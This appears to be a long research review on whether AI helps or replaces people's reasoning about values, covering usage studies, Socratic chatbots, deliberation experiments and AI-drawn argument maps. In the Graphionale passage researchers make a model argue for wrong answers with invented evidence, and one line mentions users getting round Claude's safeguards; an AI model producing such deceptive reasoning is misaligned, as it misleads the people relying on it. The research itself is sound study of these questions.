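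Researchers at Stanford found a similar mixture of control and delegation in about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. In over half of the conversations, people handed over a consequential task, one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Even people who directed the work varied in how much of the result they understood.

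### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025, to find those in which AI might take over a person's judgement. The lead researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for three risks, which were that a user would come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

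On value judgements, a conversation is rated "none" if the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. It is rated "moderate" if she regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right, for example by asking it whether she is a good person. It is rated "severe" if she systematically hands her moral judgement over to the AI.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the rates of the other two were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But about 40% of the conversations were about software, where hardly anyone needs moral guidance. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe risks of any kind in less than 1% of conversations about software, about 5% of those about society and culture, and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The last two figures are more relevant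 to value choices than the overall rate.

These rates are also less certain than the sample size suggests. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings in a check, but the scale has only four levels. A one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, so the true rates could be noticeably higher or lower.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as users who regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions people regretted in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements. This doesn't show there were none, because someone who has adopted an AI's values as her own has no reason to complain.

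We also can't learn much from these rates about whether AI use erodes people's ability to weigh reasons. Sharma and colleagues defined the harm by what happens to someone in a particular situation, and deliberately excluded loss of ability. A person could get steadily worse at weighing reasons over several years without having a conversation that the researchers would flag.

### What a record of a conversation leaves out

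Suppose a resident asks Claude why a harm a century away counts for so little at a 3% discount rate, reads the explanation and closes the window. The record looks the same whether she understood it or gave up halfway. If she asks a follow-up question, she may be curious or confused. She might also think about the answer for a week and discuss it with her sister, which the data wouldn't show. Anthropic acknowledges that users may check Claude's claims in their heads or by other means.

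The quality of the finished work also doesn't show whether people used AI to think or to get answers. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on a course in which researchers randomly gave some students earlier access to an AI system for learning proofs. These students scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing students' chat records with their exam results is also inconclusive, because students who try a problem before asking for help, or who ask for hints instead of answers, may already be more capable or motivated.

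Users may not be able to tell how much they learned. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage data of about 9,700 people, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said this about as often as everyone else. Anthropic points out that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more. The Turkish students who learned less with GPT-4 didn't notice that they had.

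### Who owns the data

Researchers outside the companies can't easily check any of these figures. Anthropic says they can use either analyses that companies publish, which often address the companies' own questions, or public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Companies decide which categories to count and which results to release. OpenAI's distinction between asking and doing, for instance, helps economists study what work ChatGPT performs, but it doesn't separate requests for explanations from requests for verdicts.

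The Stanford study was part of an attempt to open this data to outside researchers. Three groups wrote their own questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the groups received only totals and descriptions of common patterns. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the groups were free to publish unflattering findings, although Anthropic made the final decision about which data to share. For the Stanford study, Anthropic removed or edited descriptions covering 4.28% of the conversations it reviewed, mainly to avoid revealing how people got around its safeguards.

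Having Claude read the conversations protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to find. According to the appendix, if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from researchers at Oxford because it suspected a badly worded question had produced misleading results. The company has also published unfavorable findings, including those of Sharma and colleagues, so there is no reason to assume it hides all of them. But outsiders can't tell what an independent reading of the same conversations would find.

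### How well people check AI's advice

Experiments can directly test whether people check AI's answers, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had high school seniors in Estonia solve math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. As mentioned earlier, reading a short text about AI did not significantly reduce how often students accepted the wrong recommendations.

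The text explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students who read it also rejected more good advice, so it may have made them more suspicious but no better at judging. Longer training with practice might help more. But these students could have tested each recommendation by working through the puzzle, which nobody can do with advice on how much future people matter.

People may also struggle to explain why they accepted a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students gave written reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions about their writing. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave vague approval, and some repeated the AI's own rationale. Students who rejected a suggestion with faulty logic had usually spotted the error, but they paid less attention to whether the AI had made up its facts. An app that asks users for a reason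 before they accept its advice could therefore collect many reasons without prompting much thought.

### Defaults and motives

Reflection is probably a small part of how people use AI. Many people use it to find things out, and many keep control of the result. But personal and moral questions make up a small share of conversations, and people who ask them often come away with a recommendation. Companies could change this by redesigning their products if people offload their thinking mainly because the default settings encourage it, but redesign would help much less if most people simply want an answer.

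A product's design seems to affect how much work people hand over to AI. The June 2026 Economic Index compared ordinary Claude conversations with Claude Code, a tool that can carry out long tasks on its own. For blog posts and articles, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. People also left more decisions to Claude Code when both ran the same kind of model. But they may have opened Claude Code because they already wanted to hand the job over, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the reason for choosing it.

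There is somewhat better evidence that motives matter. ChatGPT users delegate far more at work than at home, even though the product is the same. In feedback that Claude users submitted, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's judgement received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. In some of the conversations about romance, people repeatedly asked Claude for the exact words to send, then came back for the next message.

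Some people may want to avoid making the decision themselves. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons, even though they found advice with reasons more plausible. The same happened when the researchers attributed the advice to a human-sounding "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The paper's explanation is that advice relieves people of having to decide, though the experiment doesn't prove this. The results do suggest that adding better arguments to an AI's recommendation won't necessarily make people weigh them.

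To learn whether people get answers from AI because they want them or because the tool gives them by default, researchers could ask people what they want before they start, then randomly give them a tool that either answers or asks questions. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) used part of this method. German students aged 14 and 15 chose their goals before talking to an AI, and the options ranged from understanding a concept to finishing as soon as possible. But every student had to send at least six relevant messages, so the study can't show who would have stopped after one.

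Until someone runs such a trial, the most plausible reading is that motives determine whether people want to reflect, and defaults affect how far they get once they do. Students didn't write to Khanmigo more when its chat began opening automatically, which fits this reading. A Socratic tool may therefore do more for residents who have already agreed to spend an evening considering the sea wall than for someone who opens a chatbot to find out how to vote.

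## Does being questioned by an AI improve reasoning about values?

Someone who has set aside an evening to think about the sea wall could tell an AI her principles and ask which choice fits them best, or she could have it question the principles themselves. Philosophers proposed both kinds of system before chatbots were good enough to try them. In a large experiment published in October 2026, a few minutes with a questioning chatbot modestly improved how people argued in a discussion right afterwards. It is still unknown whether the improvement lasts.

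### An adviser that applies the user's principles

People often fail to live up to their principles. A shopper who cares about animals may buy the wrong eggs because she has no time at the shelf to find out how the hens lived. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would gather the facts, apply her principles and identify the option that fits them best. It could also rank several options.

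They model the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser tells each person what they ought to do given their own principles. It might therefore tell a resident who discounts the future at 3% to oppose the sea wall, and tell her neighbour, who doesn't discount it at all, to support it, and both would be good advice by the adviser's standard.

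The main objection is that such an adviser could become an echo chamber. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can hardly improve people morally if it only helps them follow principles they already accept, however bad those are. Giubilini and Savulescu would rule out some principles, but choosing which ones requires taking a stand on what is right, which the design was meant to avoid. Galatolo and colleagues also object that the user does none of the deliberating.

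Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial reply. Many people have no moral theory to type in, so the adviser could ask them what they consider right in various situations and work out their rules from the answers. It could also suggest considerations they had overlooked, which might help them develop morally. But once the adviser has recorded a user's rules, it can apply them to later choices without asking again. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that people's values often change, and that people don't always recognise their own values. A resident may no longer accept a rule she gave the adviser before she had grandchildren.

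### A Socratic assistant

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI assistant that would mostly ask the user questions. Their aim, which Volkman and Gabriels quote in *AI Moral Enhancement*, is "to help the agent to learn to reason ethically", rather than to tell her which actions match particular values. According to *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, the assistant would also provide information and point out faults in the user's arguments.

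In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) defends this design on grounds of autonomy. In his view, a person governs her own actions when she has thought about the values behind them, identifies with those values, and has the resolve to act on them. A drug that made her more altruistic might improve her behaviour, but it would bypass this thinking. A program that exploited her biases to nudge her towards the right choice would also bypass it, even if she remained free to refuse. Lara wants the assistant to follow rules of reasoning without favouring any conclusion. He thinks that, with certain precautions, it could do this better than a human instructor using the same method.

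Critics doubt that the assistant can stay neutral. Good moral judgement takes more than logic, so Lara and Deckers also want it to check whether the user's judgements are ethically plausible. Volkman and Gabriels observe that this check brings in moral content. For example, a resident might argue validly, from premises she accepts, that people born after 2100 don't matter at all. An assistant that checked only her logic would have to let this pass, so to object it would have to call her view implausible, which means taking a side.

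Lara and Deckers respond that the assistant should present the moral content neutrally, as knowledge the user can draw on. This works fairly well for reporting what different philosophers think about future people. But the assistant still has to choose which philosophers to mention, and Galatolo and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't specify how the assistant should reason.

### A dialogue about the sea wall

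Suppose a resident tells a Socratic assistant that the city shouldn't build the wall, because it owes nothing to people who don't exist yet. The assistant first asks whether she means that nobody can predict what those people will need, or that the city couldn't wrong them even if it knew. She means that the city couldn't wrong them.

The assistant then offers a counterexample. A city buries toxic waste in drums that last for 120 years and then leak under a school. All the children who fall ill were born long after the burial. Did the city wrong them? She thinks it did, so she has to give up her claim that a city never wrongs people who don't exist when it acts. She now says that a city must not harm future people but needn't pay to protect them from something it didn't cause, such as a rising sea.

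Finally, the assistant tests whether she applies the new principle consistently. Earlier in the conversation she supported a new reservoir, although most of the people who will drink from it haven't been born. The assistant asks why the city should build the reservoir if it needn't pay to help future people. She could give up the reservoir, give up the principle, or find a relevant difference between the two cases. She answers that living residents need the reservoir anyway, and that she is glad if other people benefit from it later.

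She still opposes the wall, but her new reason commits her to more than the old one did. If engineers showed that a cheaper wall would also protect today's streets, she would have to reconsider. She could probably also defend her view better if a neighbour challenged it.

The assistant never told her what to conclude, but its choice of example influenced her conclusion. If it had asked about a couple who decide not to have children, she would probably have said that the couple wrong nobody, and she might have kept her original principle.

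### Seven minutes with a chatbot before a discussion

Haiwen Li, Manon Revel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested a chatbot that asks questions of this kind in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. The experiment covered 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies:

- ending federal funding for public broadcasters
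- requiring people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for low earners, to work, study or do community service
- letting local police use live facial recognition in public places

Participants rated how much they agreed with the policy, then spent seven minutes preparing in one of three randomly assigned ways. Some talked to the chatbot. Others answered three questions in writing: what their main reason was, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might argue. The control group watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text chat for ten minutes, without any AI, in groups of three whose members had all prepared the same way.

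The chatbot ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. It had to cover the same three questions as the people who wrote, but it could respond to what each person said. It was instructed not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to keep its replies to two or three sentences. It could ask people to explain step by step how the policy would work, which often makes them realise they understand it less well than they thought. It could also raise an opposing consideration, but not one objection after another, because that might make people defensive.

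Li and colleagues scored the quality of the discussions on an adapted DQI. The differences between the conditions, in SD, were:

| Groups | Chatbot compared with video | Chatbot compared with writing | Writing compared with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 391 | +0.31 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| 303 with opposing views | +0.38 | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| 88 without opposing views | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.04 |

Across all groups, both of the chatbot's advantages were statistically significant. About 62% of the groups that had used it scored above the median control group. Writing made no detectable difference, so simply setting aside time to reflect doesn't explain the result. The chatbot's gain over the video was small in absolute terms: 0.23 points per message on a scale that goes above 13.

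It is less clear what people did better. Those who had used the chatbot justified their claims more fully than those who had written instead. The chatbot users also seemed to justify their claims more, respect counterarguments more and try harder to find agreement than the control group, but each of these differences could be due to chance.

### What the chatbot contributed

In one of two examples the researchers give from the transcripts, a man supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, he admitted he couldn't say. He later remarked that health makes wealth possible, and the chatbot asked how that fitted with his principle. He then noticed that the policy seemed circular, since people need to be healthy to work but would have to work to keep their healthcare.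 In the group discussion, he said the requirement might unfairly hurt people with health problems.

In the other example, a participant opposed facial recognition because of concerns about privacy and consent. The chatbot told her that a supporter might see some loss of privacy as necessary to identify suspects quickly, and asked how such a person would answer her concerns. She told her group that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people, but she remained strongly opposed. In this case the chatbot itself had supplied much of the argument for the technology, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being questioned.

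Information may also have contributed. The chatbot couldn't search the web, so it suggested that people who asked for facts look them up. More people in the chatbot condition than in the others said they had sought outside information. To find out how much the questions themselves matter, researchers could compare this chatbot with a briefing that contains the same facts and objections.

The writing exercise, unlike the chatbot, made people more likely to admit that they didn't know enough about the policy. About 42% of the writers admitted this, compared with 22% of chatbot users, and the writers also rated their understanding lower afterwards. If good reasoning includes recognising one's own ignorance, writing may have improved it more than the chatbot did, although it also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

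### The role of disagreement

Li and colleagues found a clear gain only in groups whose members had started out on opposite sides. This may be because the chatbot mainly prepares people to face someone who disagrees with them. Participants who used it reported understanding the other side's reasons better than participants in the other two conditions did (by 0.16 to 0.17 SD), and that understanding is less useful in a group whose members all agree.

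The scoring may also play a part. A message that doesn't mention a counterargument gets zero for respecting counterarguments, even if nobody in the group has raised one. People who agree with one another can therefore score lower just because nobody has disagreed.

The experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot fails when everyone agrees. With only 88 such groups, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gain as large as the one in the other groups. Most of the 88 also discussed public broadcasting, and none discussed Medicaid, so the topic could account for some of the difference.

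When everyone in a group was on the same side, discussion made their opinions more extreme, however they had prepared. The increase was smallest among people who had used the chatbot, but the difference between conditions could be due to chance. A resident who reflects with an AI might therefore still become more extreme if she then talks only to neighbours who share her view of the sea wall.

### Changes of opinion and the scoring model

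The chatbot also made people reconsider sooner. During the seven minutes, 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about equally far in all three conditions, and in the same direction on average. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people. Steering is a concern because people in other research followed ChatGPT's moral advice whether or not it gave reasons. But the result covers only three policies, and the researchers acknowledge that even a carefully neutral chatbot could subtly influence opinion.

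In the experiment, the same model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to people who picked up its style. The researchers therefore had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore every message, and the two models' average scores for each group correlated at 0.88. However, both are Google models and might favour the same style.

Human ratings are a better check. Three people rated each of 108 messages, and their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 on the 89 messages that both the raters and Gemma counted as relevant. Scores for respect towards the groups affected by a policy correlated at only 0.05, partly because most messages got the same score. The overall result is probably not just an artefact of the scoring, but the scores for individual components are less reliable.

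### Supportive and contrarian teammates

An AI could also take part in the discussion itself. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 university students discuss how to program a self-driving car for an unavoidable accident. The car could protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random to treat every life equally. Some groups had three students. In the others, GPT-5 secretly replaced the third student. It played either a supportive teammate, who was warm and sought consensus, or a contrarian, who questioned assumptions and raised other views.

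The researchers measured moral reasoning by the share of a speaker's claims that came with a reason or a qualification. For example, "The car should swerve because that saves more people, unless the pedestrians ignored a red light" has both, while "The car should swerve" has neither. The average score was 0.86 in groups with the supportive AI, 0.77 in groups with the contrarian AI and 0.76 in groups without AI. The only statistically significant difference was between the supportive AI groups and the groups without AI, about 0.4 standard deviations.

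The contrarian acted more like the Socrates people expect, but students who talked with it reasoned no better on this measure. This fits Li and colleagues' decision to stop their chatbot from raising a series of objections. People may explain themselves more fully to someone who seems friendly. But the measure counts reasons and qualifications regardless of their quality, so a student who only copied the AI's careful phrasing would also score higher.

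Groups with an AI also had one fewer student, so the comparison with the all-human groups partly reflects who was talking. Conversations in the AI groups also stayed closer to the same moral themes. Jin and colleagues interpret this mainly as better focus, but acknowledge that it could mean a group had settled on a view too early.

After the ten-minute discussion, the students chose again on their own and explained their choice. About a fifth changed their minds, with no detectable difference between the conditions. The AI also had no detectable effect on how many moral considerations students brought together in their written explanations. That analysis controlled for how well students reasoned in the discussion, so it could miss a benefit that came through better discussion. Still, there was no sign that students who argued well with the supportive AI went on to write better arguments without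 it.

### How well models reason about values

An assistant has to reason well to ask questions that reveal real gaps in someone's thinking. Galatolo and colleagues tested models' moral reasoning by dividing it into two steps. The model first works out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, then judges whether an action meets that requirement. In one case, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die. Given the value of sanctity, the model might derive the rule that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, then conclude that helping the patient would break it.

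They scored 18 open models on judging such arguments and on producing their own. Qwen 2.5-32B had the best overall score, 62.19. When it produced arguments, 97% of those applying a rule to an action counted as correct, compared with 70% of those deriving the rule from a value. Most of the other models were also worse at deriving rules than at applying them. So a model might be good at checking whether the sea wall meets a given standard of fairness, but worse at working out what fairness between generations requires.

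These figures are rough because another model marked the arguments, and in a test it agreed with human judges only about 75% of the time. They are also out of date, since the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and much stronger systems have appeared since. A better model might ask better questions, but its score wouldn't show whether the people who answered them reasoned any better.

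### How people judge their own reflection

People may not notice when they need questioning. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to write about a major decision, such as whether to have children or move to another country. A chatbot introduced the topic and encouraged them to give details, but it was designed not to challenge them.

The researchers then measured how many aspects of the decision each person considered, such as their feelings or other people's perspectives, and how far they developed each one. Some people considered several aspects superficially, while others dwelt on just one. Participants generally thought their reflections were broader and deeper than the researchers' measures showed. Most welcomed the idea of help, but in their comments they didn't acknowledge that their thinking might have been narrow.

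The study doesn't show that challenging questions would have helped, since nobody was asked any. But it is a reason to discount one of the more favourable findings in Li and colleagues' experiment, that most users agreed the chatbot had helped them think more carefully.

### Lasting and unaided gains

None of these studies tested whether the benefits last. Li and colleagues' experiment took about half an hour. It does show that people could use what they had gained without the chatbot a few minutes later, because no AI took part in the group discussions. But they were discussing the policy they had just reflected on, so they may have learned some arguments about Medicaid without getting any better at examining their values. By the end of the discussion, most of the differences in how people rated their own understanding, empathy and readiness to discuss the policy had disappeared.

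The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a point similar to Krakauer's. In a passage quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, he argues that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to be "truly" enhanced by it. A resident's reasoning has improved only if she starts to think of examples like the toxic waste herself.

With repeated use, people might start asking themselves the assistant's questions, or they might stop looking for objections because they expect the assistant to find them. Researchers could use the writing exercise to find out which, since on its own it did not detectably improve the quality of discussion. If people practised with the chatbot for several weeks, then did the same exercise on an unfamiliar policy and argued better afterwards than people who had never practised, that would suggest they had learned to question themselves.

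## Does drawing an argument as a map help, and what does AI add?

People can also look for gaps in their reasoning by drawing it as an argument map. Students who practised this for a term got noticeably better at analysing arguments, although the main studies didn't assign students to the courses at random. Language models can now draw reasonable maps of short texts, but there is little evidence about what people learn when a model draws the map for them.

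### A map of the sea-wall argument

An argument map arranges reasons and objections beneath a main claim. A reason often consists of several claims, called co-premises, that support the conclusion only in combination. A rebuttal is an objection to an objection. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a style of map in which co-premises sit together under one bracket, while a claim that would support the conclusion by itself gets its own. A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text leaves out.

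For example, a councillor might say that the city should build the sea wall instead of a hospital, because the wall would save 900 lives about eighty years from now and the hospital would save only 300 in the next few years. As a map, her argument and a short dispute about it look like this:

- The city should build the wall, not the hospital.
  - Because (co-premises):
    - 1. The wall would save 900 lives about eighty years from now.
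    - 2. The hospital would save 300 lives in the next few years.
    - 3. (Unstated) A life saved in eighty years counts as much as a life saved now.
      - However: 4. People owe more to the living than to strangers who don't exist yet.
        - However: 5. Many of the people the wall would save will be grandchildren of today's residents.

To find the unstated premise, the person drawing the map asks whether someone could accept the stated premises and still reject the conclusion. Someone who discounts future lives at 3% a year could. They would count 900 lives in eighty years as about equal to 85 today, so they would build the hospital. The councillor's argument therefore needs something like premise 3, a value choice she had made without stating it. Now that it is on the map, an opponent can object to it directly instead of disputing the engineers' figures.

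Some objections attack the step from the premises to the conclusion rather than the premises themselves. Philosophers call this an undercut. For example, a resident might accept 1, 2 and 3 but point out that the city could build the hospital now and the wall in thirty years, which would still be early enough to save the 900.

Deciding what to add to a map takes judgement. The councillor also assumes that the city should choose whatever saves the most lives, and a stricter map would include that assumption. She can't find out from a map whether premise 3 is true.

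### Courses built around mapping

The philosopher Tim van Gelder has done much to promote mapping as a way to teach critical thinking. The most common exercise is to read a short passage and map its argument, which van Gelder says even philosophers can find surprisingly hard (*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, 2015). In courses at the University of Melbourne that consisted largely of such exercises, students' scores on a critical thinking test rose by about 20%, or 0.87 standard deviations.

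Van Gelder and his colleagues then pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses that used mapping. Students gained about 0.7 SD on average. In the 15 studies of courses where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors, they gained 0.85 SD.

These figures overstate the effect of mapping, because each compares a class's scores at the start and end of a course, and some of the students would have improved anyway. Van Gelder estimates from other research that a semester at university adds about 0.11 SD, which leaves about 0.6 SD for the courses. He puts the gain from college teaching of critical thinking in general at 0.34 SD. But these comparisons combine studies of different students who often took different tests.

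Studies without a control group also tend to report larger gains. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) cites a large meta-analysis of all kinds of critical thinking teaching. The average effect was 0.39 SD in studies that only tested students before and after, and 0.30 SD in true experiments.

The tests are another problem. Many of the mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. In some recent studies, students took both this test and the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cullen and colleagues report that the effects were only about a third as large on the LSAT, which they consider more reliable. In *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, Van der Brugge (2018) argues that most critical thinking tests fail to meet professional standards, and that it is unclear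 whether the reliable ones measure much beyond intelligence or careful reading.

### The Princeton seminar

Cullen, van der Brugge and colleagues used the LSAT to study a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The 105 students mapped arguments from real philosophy papers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", so many of them were practising on disputes about values. They worked in groups of two or three while three instructors went round the room. They also spent about five and a half hours a week on further maps and received detailed feedback on them.

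By the end of the term, the seminar students answered 2.6 more LSAT questions correctly than at the start, while 56 other first-year students improved by 0.5. Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.71 SD (95% interval 0.37 to 1.04), based on the spread of students' gains, which is narrower than the spread of their scores. Measured against the spread of scores on the first test, the advantage was about 0.5 SD. Adjusting for the seminar students' lower starting scores, which gave them more room to improve, reduces it to just under 0.4 SD.

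The seminar students also wrote better essays. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar compared 15 of their essays with 44 from a philosophy lecture course on the same readings. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of structure, accuracy and understanding. Writing an essay is closer to defending a view about values than taking a multiple-choice test is.

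The study's main weakness is that students applied for the seminar and the university chose among them through its usual admissions process. Most of the control students had wanted a place but couldn't get one, which makes the groups more alike in motivation, though perhaps not fully. The control students also had no training in analysing arguments by any method. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of drawing maps from the effects of small classes, frequent feedback and a whole term spent on arguments.

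A review chapter, *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, gives some reason to think those other features matter. It reports the largest gains mainly in courses that focus on computer-assisted mapping. But it cites two meta-analyses suggesting that the best method may be for a specially trained instructor to teach critical thinking as part of another subject, with discussion and a problem to work on. The Princeton seminar used maps, but it also had much of this.

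### Randomized experiments on reading maps

When van Gelder reviewed the field, nobody had run a large randomized trial of a whole mapping course. There were shorter randomized experiments, but they mainly tested how well students remembered an argument. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping* (2013), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart gave 131 students in Ireland ten minutes to study a 30-statement argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a ready-made map. In a lecture hall, students who read the map scored 8.0 out of 28 on a memory test, compared with 5.8 for those who read the text.

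The map didn't help students understand the argument. When asked whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim, both groups got only around seven right, when guessing would have got them six.

In a second experiment, with 286 students and a different argument, those who read a map again remembered more when tested immediately afterwards. A week later, their advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, students made their own maps, outlines or summaries. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that making maps also helps immediate recall, but they did not compare making a map with reading one.

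### How accurately a model can draw a map

To draw a map from a text, a language model has to find the claims, pick out the conclusion and work out which claims support or attack which others. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, divide the job into steps. Their system starts from the main conclusion, looks for the claims that bear directly on it, then the claims that bear on those, and so on. It can then add unstated premises.

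They tested the system on 42 short textbook arguments that the textbook's author had mapped by hand. It identified the main conclusion correctly in 92.5% of cases and found about 73% of the claims on the author's maps. In arguments where enough claims matched to compare links, about 81% of the links it drew were right. Two people gave the unstated premises it supplied an average rating of 2.86 out of 3.

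One of the textbook arguments is that a teacher will have to pass every student, because those who fail would leave and the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the premise that the teacher has to do what the college's board demands. This is useful because someone who rejects the conclusion might well do so by rejecting that premise.

The system did much worse on longer texts. On a standard set of student essays it recovered almost none of the links between claims, partly because the scoring required it to mark exactly the same stretches of text as the human annotators. But even when the researchers gave it the correct claims, it scored 23 out of 100 for linking them, while an older system trained for the task had scored 56 without that help. Pirozelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-5, and newer models may do better. The maps also varied considerably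 between runs, so two residents who gave a model the same essay about the sea wall might get different accounts of the essay's assumptions.

Researchers have also used language models to map material that few people would map by hand. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes projects that turned meeting transcripts and large collections of Pol.is comments into argument maps. This could save considerable time, given how long the Princeton students spent on their maps, but none of these studies measured the time saved. Someone would also have to check the model's work, which for a long text could mean reconstructing much of the argument.

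### Catching a model's mistakes

Maps may also make it easier to judge a model's own reasoning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, randomly assigned 204 people to see the same GPT-5.4 reasoning about puzzles either as an interactive map or as text with headings and bullet points. For each of 15 questions, people gave an answer, read the reasoning and then gave a final answer. For five questions, the researchers had made the model argue for a wrong answer.

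On logic puzzles in words, people who saw maps accepted the wrong reasoning less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 points on the hard questions. But on visual pattern puzzles, people who saw maps corrected the model's errors less often, by 23 points. Wang and colleagues think this is because a map of statements doesn't help people check what is in a picture.

People tended to prefer whichever format helped them less. With the word puzzles, those who saw maps were less satisfied and thought they had learned less. The maps also seem to have helped mainly people who enjoy hard thinking, but they made those people more likely to reject sound reasoning too.

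Arguments about the sea wall are verbal, so the result is somewhat encouraging for AI-aided reflection. But a logic puzzle has a correct answer, and an argument for a wrong one tends to contain detectable errors. When the researchers checked 60 maps that the model had drawn in support of wrong answers, they found false or invented evidence in 26 and faulty conclusions in 30. A one-sided map of the case for the wall might contain no such errors, so a reader would have to notice what was missing.

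### Does the learning come from the drawing?

No trial appears to compare people who drew their own maps with people who received maps from an AI. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a model's reasoning, and tested people while they could still see that reasoning. The Princeton students filled in blanks on ready-made maps in their weekly problem sets for the first four weeks and then drew maps from scratch, but no comparison group studied finished maps instead.

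The closest evidence concerns concept maps, which show how ideas relate but needn't contain an argument. *Studying and Constructing Concept Maps* (2018) pooled 142 results from 11,814 people. Making a concept map improved learning by 0.72 standard deviations compared with other activities, a larger benefit than studying one. However, the comparison between making and studying maps mostly relies on different studies, and people who make maps may also spend longer on the material.

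Much of what people learn from argument mapping may come from drawing the map themselves. To find premise 3, they have to notice that the councillor's conclusion doesn't follow from her figures. If a model has already filled in the premise, they only have to decide whether they agree with it. They may still reflect on it, but they get no practice at finding missing premises, so a map-drawing tool could easily replace the ability it was supposed to strengthen.

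A model could instead comment on maps that people draw. Van Gelder considers the shortage of instructors who can give good feedback a key obstacle to teaching mapping more widely, and hoped that software would eventually provide that feedback. A resident could map her own case for the wall, and the model could prompt her to explain what connects her figures to her conclusion. But a text can have several good maps, and a model that used its own as the answer key would correct people who had made no mistake. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system's maps often differed from the textbook's only because the system kept two sentences together that the textbook's author had split.

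### Adding missing arguments to a discussion

An AI can also point out missing arguments during a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes ArgumentBot, which does this without drawing a map. The researchers asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and compiled a list. During a ten-minute text chat, a language model compared the conversation with the list after two, five and eight minutes. Each time, it picked a missing argument at random and posted a message asking whether the group had considered it.

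Vuk and colleagues tested the bot in two preregistered randomized experiments in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in groups of four or five. They removed the bot's own messages before counting how many different arguments from the list each group had used:

| How the bot appeared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
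| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

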